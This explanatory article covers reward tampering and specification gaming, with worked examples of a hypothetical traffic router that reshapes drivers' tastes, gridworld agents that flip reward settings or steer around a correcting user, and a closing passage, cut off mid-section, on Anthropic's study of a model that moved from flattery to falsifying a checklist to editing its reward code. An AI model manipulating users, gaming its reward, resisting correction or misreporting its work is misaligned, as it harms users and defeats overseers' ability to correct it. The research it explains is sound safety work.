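# Reward tampering and the manipulation of users by optimising systems

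## Rewards, human feedback and how a system can exploit them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training computer systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called a reward, that scores the result. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. Sometimes a system can collect a high reward without doing what its designers intended. If the reward depends on what people click, choose or praise, the system can collect more of it by changing people's tastes, opinions or judgement of its work. Researchers treat such cases as a form of reward tampering, which means improperly influencing the process that produces the reward.

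### An agent and its reward

In a robot vacuum cleaner, the controller is the agent and the flat is its environment. The state is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the robot, the dirt and any chairs in the way. An action is a single move, such as a left turn. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule. The reward function turns what happens into a number, such as one point for every gram of dust that reaches the bin. Most algorithms repeat a cycle, set out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), in which the agent observes the state, acts, and then receives the next state and a reward.

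Training aims at a sum of rewards over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0\right]$$

The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is the sum of the rewards $R$ for each state and action, from the starting state $s_0$ to the last step $T$, averaged over all possible chance outcomes. An optimal policy maximises this average.

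The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count. With a horizon of one step, a robot in a clean hallway gains nothing by driving towards a dusty kitchen, because it picks up no dust on the way. A horizon of fifty steps makes the drive worthwhile. Many designers reduce later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

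How far ahead a system optimises matters here because changing a person's habits or opinions often takes effort now and brings rewards later. David Lindner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), made the same point about tampering in general. If training gives an action no credit for later rewards, an agent gains nothing by using that action to make those rewards easier to get. He added that an agent may still have reason to use bad means that earn reward within a single step.

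The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but the robot is rewarded for grams of dust in its bin. It can earn more reward without making the floor any cleaner by tipping out the bin and sweeping up the same dust again. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task as the designer means it, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. In the paper's notation, the observed reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta$ stands for the settings of the reward function. The intended settings $\Theta_*$ stay fixed, but the implemented settings $\Theta_t$ can change while the system runs, and the agent's own actions may help cause the change.

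### How people enter the reward

Designers often base the reward on what people do, without asking them anything. The designers of a news feed may count clicks, and those of a navigation service may count minutes per trip. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to earn them by fitting posts to each user's interests, not by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

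People can also act as raters. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine an automated personal assistant that asks its user how satisfied they are and uses the answer as its reward. They define the true reward as the user's satisfaction judged by the preferences the user would ideally hold, before any manipulation. The user's answer can differ from this because of their state of mind or biases in the information they have received.

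Ratings are slow to gather, and training a large system takes far more scores than a group of raters could supply by hand. Designers therefore train a second system, the reward model, to predict what people would say. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed this as a general research direction, on the ground that users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want and cannot write it down as a formula. In the common version, people look at two outputs and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give every output a score $r$ such that the difference between scores predicts the choice:

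$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The policy then trains against the model's scores, without further human ratings. For language models, Murphy lists this kind of human feedback alongside feedback from other AI systems and rewards that a program can verify.

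The three arrangements differ in how directly influencing a person increases the reward. A click or a live rating counts immediately. A reward model trained on last year's judgements does not change when today's user changes their mind, so a policy trained against it gains nothing by influencing that user, although it can still exploit mistakes made by last year's raters. Kumar and colleagues accept that learning only from data gathered beforehand leaves little or no opportunity for tampering, but they expect real deployments to alternate between gathering data, learning and acting. The system's earlier influence on people can then affect the reward through each new round of data.

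### Specification gaming

Most of the ways observed reward can differ from intended reward don't involve influencing anyone. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then, and one of the best known involves a robot arm and two Lego bricks.

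In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. At first they rewarded only a finished stack, and the arm learned nothing because random movement almost never produces one. They then added smaller rewards for progress: 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. They detected a grasp by the brick's height above the table, reasoning that the brick could only be up there if the arm was holding it.

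While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, the arm learned to earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. The reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upturned. A fuller specification would have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions. Popov and colleagues also ran into a different failure, in which the arm kept hold of the brick because stacking it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

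Learning the reward from people avoids having to list every condition, but a system can still exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained to grasp an object using rewards from human evaluators. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

### Reward tampering

The Lego arm could not change the formula that scored it. Designers usually assume that an agent's actions cannot affect its own task specification. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption, and they think it holds in most current experiments, where the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing inside the simulated world can affect. It fails for agents in the real world because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, every specification there has a physical form, whether a program on a computer or preferences in someone's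 head. A traffic router, for instance, might satisfy drivers more easily by nudging them towards nearer destinations.

Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter distinguish tampering, in which the agent changes its reward function, from reward gaming, in which it exploits a badly specified one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likens tampering to an employee hacking into the payroll system and adding a zero to their own salary. Some researchers, however, count tampering as a type of specification gaming.

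An agent can interfere with the process in three places.

- The code. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set the score directly.
- The inputs. The reward function may be intact and still receive false information. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.
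- The people. When human feedback trains or updates the reward function, an agent can work on whoever gives the feedback. This is feedback tampering. The personal assistant of Kumar and colleagues might get its user hooked on addictive games, because a user with simple, predictable wants is easier to satisfy and gives higher ratings.

Engineers can isolate a program by encrypting it or putting it on a separate machine. People are harder to isolate, particularly from a system such as a chatbot, whose job is to deal with them. Kumar and colleagues observe that an agent can more easily avoid tampering with its human supervisor if its task is to move objects than if it has to talk with that supervisor.

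### How to read a causal influence diagram

Whether an agent could gain by influencing something depends on what causes what. A causal influence diagram shows these causes and effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and other facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows which information is available when the agent decides.

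*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a directed path in such a diagram as a chain whose arrows all point the same way, such as $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$. The arrows in $A \leftarrow B \rightarrow C$ point in different directions, so changing A cannot affect C along that chain.

The click-driven recommender in *Agent Incentives* makes a good first exercise. Its square is the choice of posts and its diamond is the number of clicks. Three circles stand for the user's original opinion, the system's model of that opinion, and the user's opinion after reading the posts. Two directed paths lead from the square to the diamond:

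posts → clicks

posts → later opinion → clicks

On the first path, which the designers intended, the user sees something interesting and clicks on it. On the second, the posts change the user's opinion, and that change leads the user to click. The user's original opinion is on neither path. It affects the later opinion, but no arrow runs from the posts to it, so the system cannot alter it.

Everitt and colleagues proved a general rule for diagrams with a single decision. Influencing X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from the decision to a reward. They call such a means an instrumental control incentive, and it exists if the agent could change its expected reward by choosing its effect on X separately from all its other effects. This might be true of the user's later opinion. They suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts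 that stir up strong feelings would raise the click rate.

The diagram shows only that a recommender might gain by changing its users' opinions. If users click on three posts in ten whatever their opinion, the system gains nothing by shifting anyone's views. If calm users click on three in ten and angry users on five, it gets more clicks by making users angry. The diagram is the same in both cases, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and the strength of that dependence may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent. To establish that a particular recommender gains by changing its users, somebody has to measure or model how those users respond.

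In these diagrams, the horizon determines which rewards, drawn as diamonds, are included in the sum the system optimises. If today's posts shift opinion tomorrow, and that opinion affects tomorrow's clicks, the path ends in tomorrow's diamond. When the sum excludes that diamond, the path no longer leads to any reward the system optimises. A path through the user's mood in the next ten seconds to the next click would still lead to one.

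A missing path shows that influencing X would not be a means to reward, but the system may still influence X as a side effect. A feed built to win clicks could make its users lose sleep even if their tiredness did not affect clicks. The presence of an incentive also does not show what drives a given system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from control over a variable.

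The analysis also depends on the diagram's arrows being correct. If an analyst leaves out the effect of posts on users' opinions, the diagram will show a recommender with no incentive to manipulate users. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has to know the causal relationships beforehand, that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

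## A traffic router that changes where drivers want to go

In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a hypothetical example of a traffic router that is rewarded for satisfying drivers' preferences. The router could earn a high reward either by giving useful directions or by nudging drivers towards nearer, easier destinations, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear distinction between the two.

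The example takes up a few sentences of their article, and they ran no experiment on it. They also used traffic routing to illustrate a more familiar failure, in which designers wrongly assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a clever enough agent finds one. Engineers would agree that such a bug needs fixing. It is harder to say when suggesting a new destination is a failure, because many drivers would be glad to hear from a navigation app about a good restaurant closer to home.

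### The paths from a suggestion to the reward

A simpler router makes the problem easier to work through. Its reward for each trip is minus the number of minutes travelled, so a 20-minute trip earns −20. In the causal influence diagram, the square is what the router puts on the screen, which consists of a suggested destination and a route. The diamond is the reward. Circles stand for the driver's tastes, the destination the driver picks, the length of the trip and the benefit the driver gets from the outing. Two directed paths lead from the square to the diamond:

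route shown → minutes → reward

suggested destination → destination chosen → minutes → reward

The designers had the first path in mind. The second exists because drivers sometimes take suggestions, and some places are closer than others. A longer path appears when the reward covers many trips, since a suggestion today can change what the driver likes next month:

suggested destination → later tastes → later destinations → later minutes → later reward

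Arrows run from the driver's tastes, the destination and the travel time to the driver's benefit, but no arrow runs from the benefit to the reward. The router therefore gets the same reward for a trip the driver regrets as for an equally long trip the driver enjoys.

### A choice between two restaurants

A made-up example can show whether the router would gain by using the second path. Suppose a meal at restaurant A is worth 10 to the driver, and the best route there takes 35 minutes. A meal at restaurant B is worth 6, and the drive takes 15 minutes. Each minute on the road reduces the driver's benefit by 0.1. The driver's benefit is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 at A and 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 at B, so drivers left to themselves go to A, and the router's reward is −35 per trip.

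Now suppose that putting B at the top of the screen sends 60% of drivers there. The averages per trip become

$$\text{reward} = 0.4 \times (-35) + 0.6 \times (-15) = -23$$

$$\text{driver's benefit} = 0.4 \times 6.5 + 0.6 \times 4.5 = 5.3$$

The nudge raises the reward from −35 to −23 and lowers the average driver's benefit from 6.5 to 5.3. A training procedure could find it without any information about what drivers like. The procedure would try different screens, record how long the resulting trips took, and make the screens with shorter trips more common. It would then favour any change in layout or wording that sent more people to B, because each driver who switches adds 20 to the reward, although that driver's own benefit falls by 2.

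Some drivers would benefit. The 20 minutes saved are worth 2 to the driver, so anyone who values a meal at A at less than 8 is better off at B. The router earns the same reward of 20 for redirecting these drivers as for redirecting the ones who love A.

Now suppose the nudging goes on for months. Drivers get used to B and lose interest in A, until a meal at A is worth only 5 to them. Their benefit from A is now 1.5, against 4.5 from B. If asked, they would say they prefer B, and they might thank the app for introducing them to it. But they are still 2 worse off on every trip, judged by the tastes they started with.

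Finally, suppose drivers have their original tastes but A has closed. A driver who goes there spends 35 minutes on the road and gets no meal, for a benefit of −3.5. The suggestion of B, with the same wording in the same place on the screen, now gives drivers useful information.

| Situation | Change in reward if a driver goes to B instead of A | Change in the driver's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original tastes, A open | +20 | −2 |
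| Months of nudging have cut A's worth to 5 | +20 | +3 by present tastes, −2 by original tastes |
| Original tastes, A closed | +20 | +8 |

The reward is the same in every row because it measures only that a 15-minute trip replaced a 35-minute one. To tell the rows apart, designers would have to find out whether A is open and what drivers thought of it before the router made any suggestions. They would still have to decide which tastes count, as anyone must when setting an objective for people whose preferences change.

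A router optimised over a longer horizon can get more reward by changing drivers' tastes. If we now assume that the nudge above has no lasting effect, it gives an average reward of −23 on every trip. A campaign of messages that puts people off A moves only 30% of drivers on the first trip, for an average reward of −29, but afterwards everyone prefers B and the reward is −15 per trip. The nudge is better over a single trip, but over two trips it totals −46 and the campaign −44, and the campaign's lead grows by 8 with every trip after that. A router optimised one trip at a time may still change people's tastes, but only as a side effect.

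The router that Krakovna and colleagues had in mind earns its reward by satisfying preferences, which is a better objective than short trips. If the reward were the driver's benefit, the nudge would lower it from 6.5 to 5.3, and training would discard the nudge. But this router would gain by making drivers fonder of B, because that preference is easier to satisfy. If constant praise raised the worth of a meal at B from 6 to 9, a trip there would bring a benefit of 7.5, more than a trip to A ever did.

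### Rewarding time saved

An obvious fix is to reward the router for the time it saves. The designers set a baseline for every destination, such as the time a typical driver would take without the app. The reward is the baseline for the destination entered, minus the actual minutes. If the baselines are 40 minutes for A and 20 for B, the best routes save 5 minutes on either trip, so the router no longer gets a higher reward for sending someone to B merely because B is closer.

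If a driver enters A, switches to B at the router's suggestion, and the designers still use A's baseline of 40, the router earns 25 for the 15-minute trip. The designers can avoid this by recalculating the baseline whenever the destination changes.

Even then, the path from the suggestion to the reward remains, and different baselines bring the incentive back. Suppose that a meal at restaurant C is also worth 6. Most people take a congested main road to get there, so its baseline is 50 minutes, but the router can offer a back route that takes 38. A trip to C gives the router a reward of 12, against 5 for a trip to A, while the driver's benefit falls from 6.5 to 2.2. The router now gets more reward by sending people further than they meant to go, to places with high baselines. Better estimates would help only in part, because a good route saves more time on some journeys than on others.

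The router also still has an incentive to change drivers' habits. Over many trips, it gets more reward if drivers go to C regularly, or get used to setting out at rush hour, when there is more time to save. It gets more reward if they drive more often, because each trip now adds to the total. Under the original reward, each trip reduced the total, so a driver who stayed at home improved it.

The repair also removes the router's incentive to send drivers to B when A has closed, which the designers would want to keep. The router earns 5 whether it guides a driver quickly to A's locked door or to B. Path-specific objectives, which credit a system only for effects along approved causal paths, are a more general version of this repair and face the same problem.

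### What navigation apps optimise

Real route finders have more complicated objectives than minimising travel time. Johann Lau, a product manager at Google, explained in *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) that the app combines live traffic with past patterns to predict how fast each road will be later in the journey. It also considers whether a road is paved, how large and direct it is, what local governments report about tolls and closures, and what drivers report about accidents.

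*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google researchers later learned the weights of such factors from drivers' behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain what people do. The researchers gave every road segment a reward, computed the route with the highest total reward between two points, compared it with the route a driver had taken, and adjusted the rewards to bring the two closer. They trained on 110 million trips. Worldwide, the resulting routes matched the driver's exactly on 49.6% of the trips held back for testing, compared with 38.9% for the fastest predicted route and 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. In Nottingham, the model corrected an error in the map, which marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes.

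Unlike the hypothetical router, this one cannot change where drivers want to go. The driver supplies the destination, which is fixed in the mathematics as the end of the trip, so no choice of route can change it. Drivers' behaviour does affect the reward, however, and Google gathered the trips while people had navigation switched on, so the app's earlier advice probably shaped some of the routes the model learned from. The researchers accept that their policy will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences, but they attribute this to noisy and poorly chosen routes in the data.

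Navigation apps have well-documented effects on people who aren't using them. *Reducing Urban Traffic Congestion Due To Localized Routing Decisions* (2020) attributes these effects to most apps' objective of minimising the individual driver's travel time, regardless of street capacity or other drivers' choices. *Popularity-based Alternative Routing* (2024) adds that services offering several routes can increase congestion and emissions if they ignore how popular each road already is.

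The best-known complaints concern Waze, an app that relies on reports from its users. Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City, filled with through-traffic at rush hour as Waze sent drivers around the busy highway. The town briefly closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) modelled Leonia's streets on the assumption that Waze always picks the faster route. In the model, drivers start cutting through the town when highway traffic slows below about 31 miles per hour, at which point the highway stretch takes more than four minutes. If the town could make each of its own road segments up to 75% slower, drivers would stay on the highway until traffic there fell to 19 miles per hour. Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, in a shorter paper with the same main title, describe some residents elsewhere reporting false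 road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that Waze would send drivers somewhere else.

Changing a router's objective moves traffic elsewhere. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, built routers for San Francisco, New York, London and Manila that favoured scenery, safety or simplicity over speed. Scenic routing moved cars from highways to the areas around parks and, in some cases, to richer areas. They also audited Google Maps and MapQuest and found that both probably choose simpler routes with more highway driving over the fastest path, but that this has no major side effects compared with fastest-path routing.

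The harm to Leonia is a side effect of Waze's routing. The town's peace and quiet has no effect on Waze's estimate of a driver's travel time, so disturbing it brings no reward. The router doesn't change what anyone wants, and drivers still end up where they had planned to go.

### Apps and proposals that suggest destinations

Google Maps now suggests where to go. Its Ask Maps feature, built on Google's Gemini models, answers questions in ordinary language. *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"* (Jacobs) gives the example of a request for a cosy vegetarian restaurant with a table for four at seven o'clock, halfway between two places in New York. The feature draws on reviews, photos and the places a user has searched for or saved, and can then book the table. It can also plan a road trip with recommended stops (Shrivastava, *Gemini in Google Maps now lets you ask complex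 questions*). In November 2026 Google added itineraries and appointment booking and began extending the feature to more than 30 European countries (Steele, 2026, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*).

Unlike a plain route finder, a product of this kind makes suggestions that can affect where its users choose to go. Whether it has an incentive to use that influence against them depends on what Google trains it to achieve, and a list of its data sources isn't enough to determine that.

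Businesses can already pay to influence where drivers stop. Search Engine Journal's *Google Maps Launches AI Conversational Search With Ask Maps* notes that Google sells promoted pins and search advertisements in Maps, and that Google executives declined to say whether businesses might one day pay for a place in Ask Maps' recommendations. Jacobs reports that a Google product manager said at the launch that paid listings did not affect those recommendations. When a stop is advertised, the steering is deliberate. Google decided to sell the space and a business decided to buy it, so anyone who objects knows whose decision to challenge. The advertisements steer drivers towards businesses that pay, whether or not those places are easy to reach.

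Some researchers have proposed influencing drivers' choices to reduce congestion. The mildest version doesn't change where drivers go. In *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives*, Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky (2022) offered simulated drivers rewards for taking other routes, and cut congestion by up to 11% in tests with traffic data from the Los Angeles area.

Leng, Rudolph and colleagues (2016), in *Managing travel demand*, went further by proposing to recommend different destinations. They studied 47,743 French and Spanish tourists who visited Andorra during one week in May 2015, using records of which masts their phones had connected to. They took how often a tourist visited a place as a measure of how much the tourist liked it, and used the habits of similar people to estimate how much the tourist would like places not yet visited. Their system then chose recommendations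 to satisfy as many of these preferences as possible while keeping congestion below a limit set by the authorities. It would contact only tourists whose predicted next stop differed from the recommended one.

In simulation, recommendations based on preferences alone led to an average delay of 11.73 minutes per hour. When every tourist followed the congestion-aware recommendations, the delay fell by 52%, to 5.61 minutes, and the measure of satisfied preferences fell by 31%. When 60% followed them, the delay fell by 41% and satisfaction by 17%. Leng and colleagues openly aim to divert travellers to their "secondary" choices, and they report the resulting loss of satisfaction, which the hypothetical router's reward leaves out.

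If someone ran their method for years and kept updating the preferences from new visits, it would stop detecting the satisfaction tourists lose when they are sent to places they like less. A tourist whom the system had sent to a second-choice village five times would appear in the data as someone who likes it. Measured satisfaction would recover even if the tourist's tastes had stayed the same. Leng and colleagues didn't simulate this, but it follows from using visits as the measure of preference.

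Steering that a system learned without a designer choosing it would be a different kind of case. None of these works documents a deployed navigation system that learned to send drivers to particular destinations because doing so raised its reward. The closest evidence is a simulation of recommenders that learn from visits they caused.

In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated where people eat out, using the GPS-recorded schedules of several thousand residents in each of four American metropolitan areas. Whenever a resident went out to eat, a recommender suggested up to 20 places within reach, and the resident picked one. Every week the researchers retrained the recommender on the past four months of visits, including those that followed its own suggestions. They ran this for about three simulated years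 and compared it with a recommender that they trained only once.

With weekly retraining, between 21% and 71% of venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the city and the algorithm, compared with 5% to 30% after a single round of training. Weng and colleagues attribute 55–75% of the loss of venues to retraining. A venue that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, so the recommender stops suggesting it and it has little chance of getting back in. The most accurate algorithm mostly sent people back to places they already knew. Under that algorithm, residents mixed less with other income groups than they did in reality, by 15–21% on the researchers' measure of segregation.

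The simulation shows that a recommender can change where people in a city eat without anyone planning it, but not that a recommender would do so to earn reward. Weng and colleagues trained their algorithms to predict visits and didn't reward them for shorter trips or for making residents more predictable, so the empty restaurants are a side effect. The simulated residents also have no tastes that could change. In the main runs they follow the recommendations on every food trip, which real people wouldn't do.

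To find a real router that behaves like the hypothetical one, researchers would need to know what reward a company had used to train its system, and to compare the destinations of drivers who saw its suggestions with those of similar drivers who didn't. If the company had kept no record of what drivers liked before the suggestions began, researchers couldn't tell those who had come to prefer the nearer restaurant from those who had always preferred it.

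## Agents that alter their own reward function

The hypothetical traffic router gets more reward by changing what drivers do, while the rule that scores each trip stays the same. Some agents may be able to change the rule itself. For their paper on reward tampering, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues designed a small world where an agent can do this. They used that world to compare several ways of building agents that would have no reason to change the rule.

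### Rocks and diamonds

The world is a grid of five rows and five columns. An agent moves one cell at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. There are two rocks, one diamond and a goal area in the top right. The designers want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks outside it. At every step the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

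Each $\Theta$ is a setting that equals +1 or −1. The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed, so the agent at first gains a point for each rock and loses one for the diamond.

Three tiles change the settings. When the agent steps on the user tile, both settings take their intended values, which represents a person correcting the reward function. The other two tiles, in the bottom left, each flip one setting. The agent starts directly above the user tile with a wall on its right, so it must either cross the user tile or go around to the left.

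Suppose the agent can push all three objects into the goal area. The table compares its best results under the observed reward above and the intended reward, which always counts +1 for the diamond and −1 for each rock.

| What the agent does | Settings (diamond, rock) | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
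| Walks around the user | −1, +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Walks around the user and flips the diamond setting | +1, +1 | Diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent that maximises observed reward over a long enough run will tamper, because tampering gives the highest reward available, 3. Avoiding the user without touching the tiles earns less reward and is worse for the designers, who then get two rocks and no diamond.

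Tampering takes extra moves, so the horizon matters here too. Suppose delivering the diamond takes 10 steps, tampering and pushing in all three objects takes 20, and neither earns anything until it is complete. After $T$ steps, the agent that doesn't tamper has $T - 10$ points and the agent that does has $3(T - 20)$. The totals are equal at 25 steps, so an agent that optimises over fewer steps earns more by delivering the diamond.

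As Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering, an agent tampers if it breaks one of the conditions that the user relies on. The user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one eventually, provided these conditions hold. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the two settings tiles. Someone who saw only the moves and the scores couldn't detect the tampering, because flipping a tile would look like any other good move.

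### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. At each moment $k$, the agent predicts what its plans would do to the world and scores the results with the reward function it has now. Its objective changes from

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

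In the grid, the agent's initial settings are −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Under those settings, the tampering plan scores −1 + 2 = 1 per step, while two rocks alone score 2. Flipping the diamond setting no longer helps, because the agent judges the plan by its initial settings.

The agent's reward function can still change later, and its behaviour will change with it. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the design, which differ in whether the agent considers such changes when it plans.

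The first version of the agent plans for changes to its reward settings. It predicts that if it visits the user, it will then deliver the diamond, which its present settings score at −1. If it avoids the user, it can deliver two rocks for a score of 2. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the settings tiles alone and collects rocks. This agent has no reason to rewrite its reward function, but it has a strong reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

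The second version plans as though its present settings will guide all its later actions, so it expects to deliver two rocks whether or not it passes the user. It takes the direct route to the rocks, which crosses the user tile. It then receives the correction, makes a new plan and delivers the diamond. This good result depends partly on the map, because the design gives the agent no reason to avoid or seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent could go on collecting rocks.

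The better version depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function, which the first version would guard against, or about being unable to change it. Their choice of training algorithm may determine which version they get without their noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, naturally plan for changes to the reward function. Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may naturally ignore them.

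Both versions need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can read the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the reward settings. A function that gave extra reward for generous settings would restore the incentive to tamper. The version that plans for changes also needs the settings to reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter them to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real situations won't fully meet these conditions.

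Privacy fails if the reward function consists of somebody's tastes. A driver's liking for a restaurant affects both how well a suggestion satisfies the driver and where the driver goes. A route planner that judged every plan by the driver's current tastes might therefore still gain by changing the driver's future tastes.

### Learning what the designers intended

An agent can also treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact. Under direct learning, it starts with probabilities for what the designers might want and updates them as it receives evidence from the user. It cannot tamper with the function it is trying to maximise, because nothing it does can change what the designers originally wanted. If it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy, it goes to the user tile as soon as possible and then delivers the diamond. It would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable.

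Designers have to supply the agent's model of how evidence relates to the truth, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot check the model against it. Suppose an agent considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be the user's goal, and assumes that people state their goal correctly nine times out of ten. When the user says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% confident that the goal is rocks. It would be equally confident if it had pressured the user into saying so, unless the designers had allowed for answers given under pressure. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem about models that assume people act more or less rationally, because evidence that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption.

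In another design, counterfactual learning, the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then maximises that reward, and its actual actions don't change which reward it maximises. Similarly, the router would satisfy the tastes that drivers would have had without its suggestions.

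Counterfactual learning doesn't need a hand-written model of the evidence, but the agent must be able to learn how people come to make corrections, and that process must work the same way in the imagined history as in the real one. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction. If a user spots a fault only because the agent has done something unusual, the user would not have made that correction under the safe policy, so the agent has no reason to follow it.

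Both designs need conditions like those in the previous section. When these hold, the agent can gain from the user's feedback only by making it more informative. This usually helps the designers, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate people forcefully about what they want. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either design with the version that ignores future changes, applied here to the learning process. The agent would then have no reason to prevent the user from switching off the learning and freezing the reward function in its current form.

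### Tampering with the inputs

The agent in Everitt and colleagues' second grid can tamper with its inputs. It sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which moves with the agent like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

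In this grid, the agent plans from the same camera view that determines its reward, so every fake diamond hides something it may need to see. This limits its incentive to use fake diamonds. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can obstruct that camera and still see where it is going.

One remedy is to give the reward function the complete history of observations and actions, so that it can reward the agent only for following a sequence that is known to work. In the second grid, the agent must move one step up and one to the right, which pushes the real diamond into the goal, and then stop. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is hardly practical, since anyone who knows the right sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

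Bill Hibbard proposed a more useful remedy, basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can remember doing so. If it is good at predicting what it will see once the lens is clear, its internal model must track where the real diamond is. The reward function uses this model instead of the camera image, so the picture produces no reward.

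However, the reward function must read the model correctly. An agent might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is on the left as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may try to preserve its internal model, much as the rock-collecting agent preserves its reward function, while one that ignores them has no such incentive. The remedy also fails if no future observation could reveal whether the diamond was real, because keeping track of this would not improve the agent's predictions.

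Everitt and colleagues conclude that these designs can be combined so that neither kind of tampering is a means to reward, however capable the agent is. Their results apply to agents that choose the best policy for their objective, and the designers still have to specify a good reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model produced by real training would tamper.

### A language model that edited its reward code

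In June 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* that a language model had moved from flattery to editing its own reward code. They described this as the first known demonstration of a model generalising from relatively harmless gaming to reward tampering.

The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks, each with an opportunity to cheat. In the earliest, it earned reward by echoing the user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. Finally, they gave it access to a version of its own code, which it could edit to raise its score. They never trained it in this setting, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier tasks.

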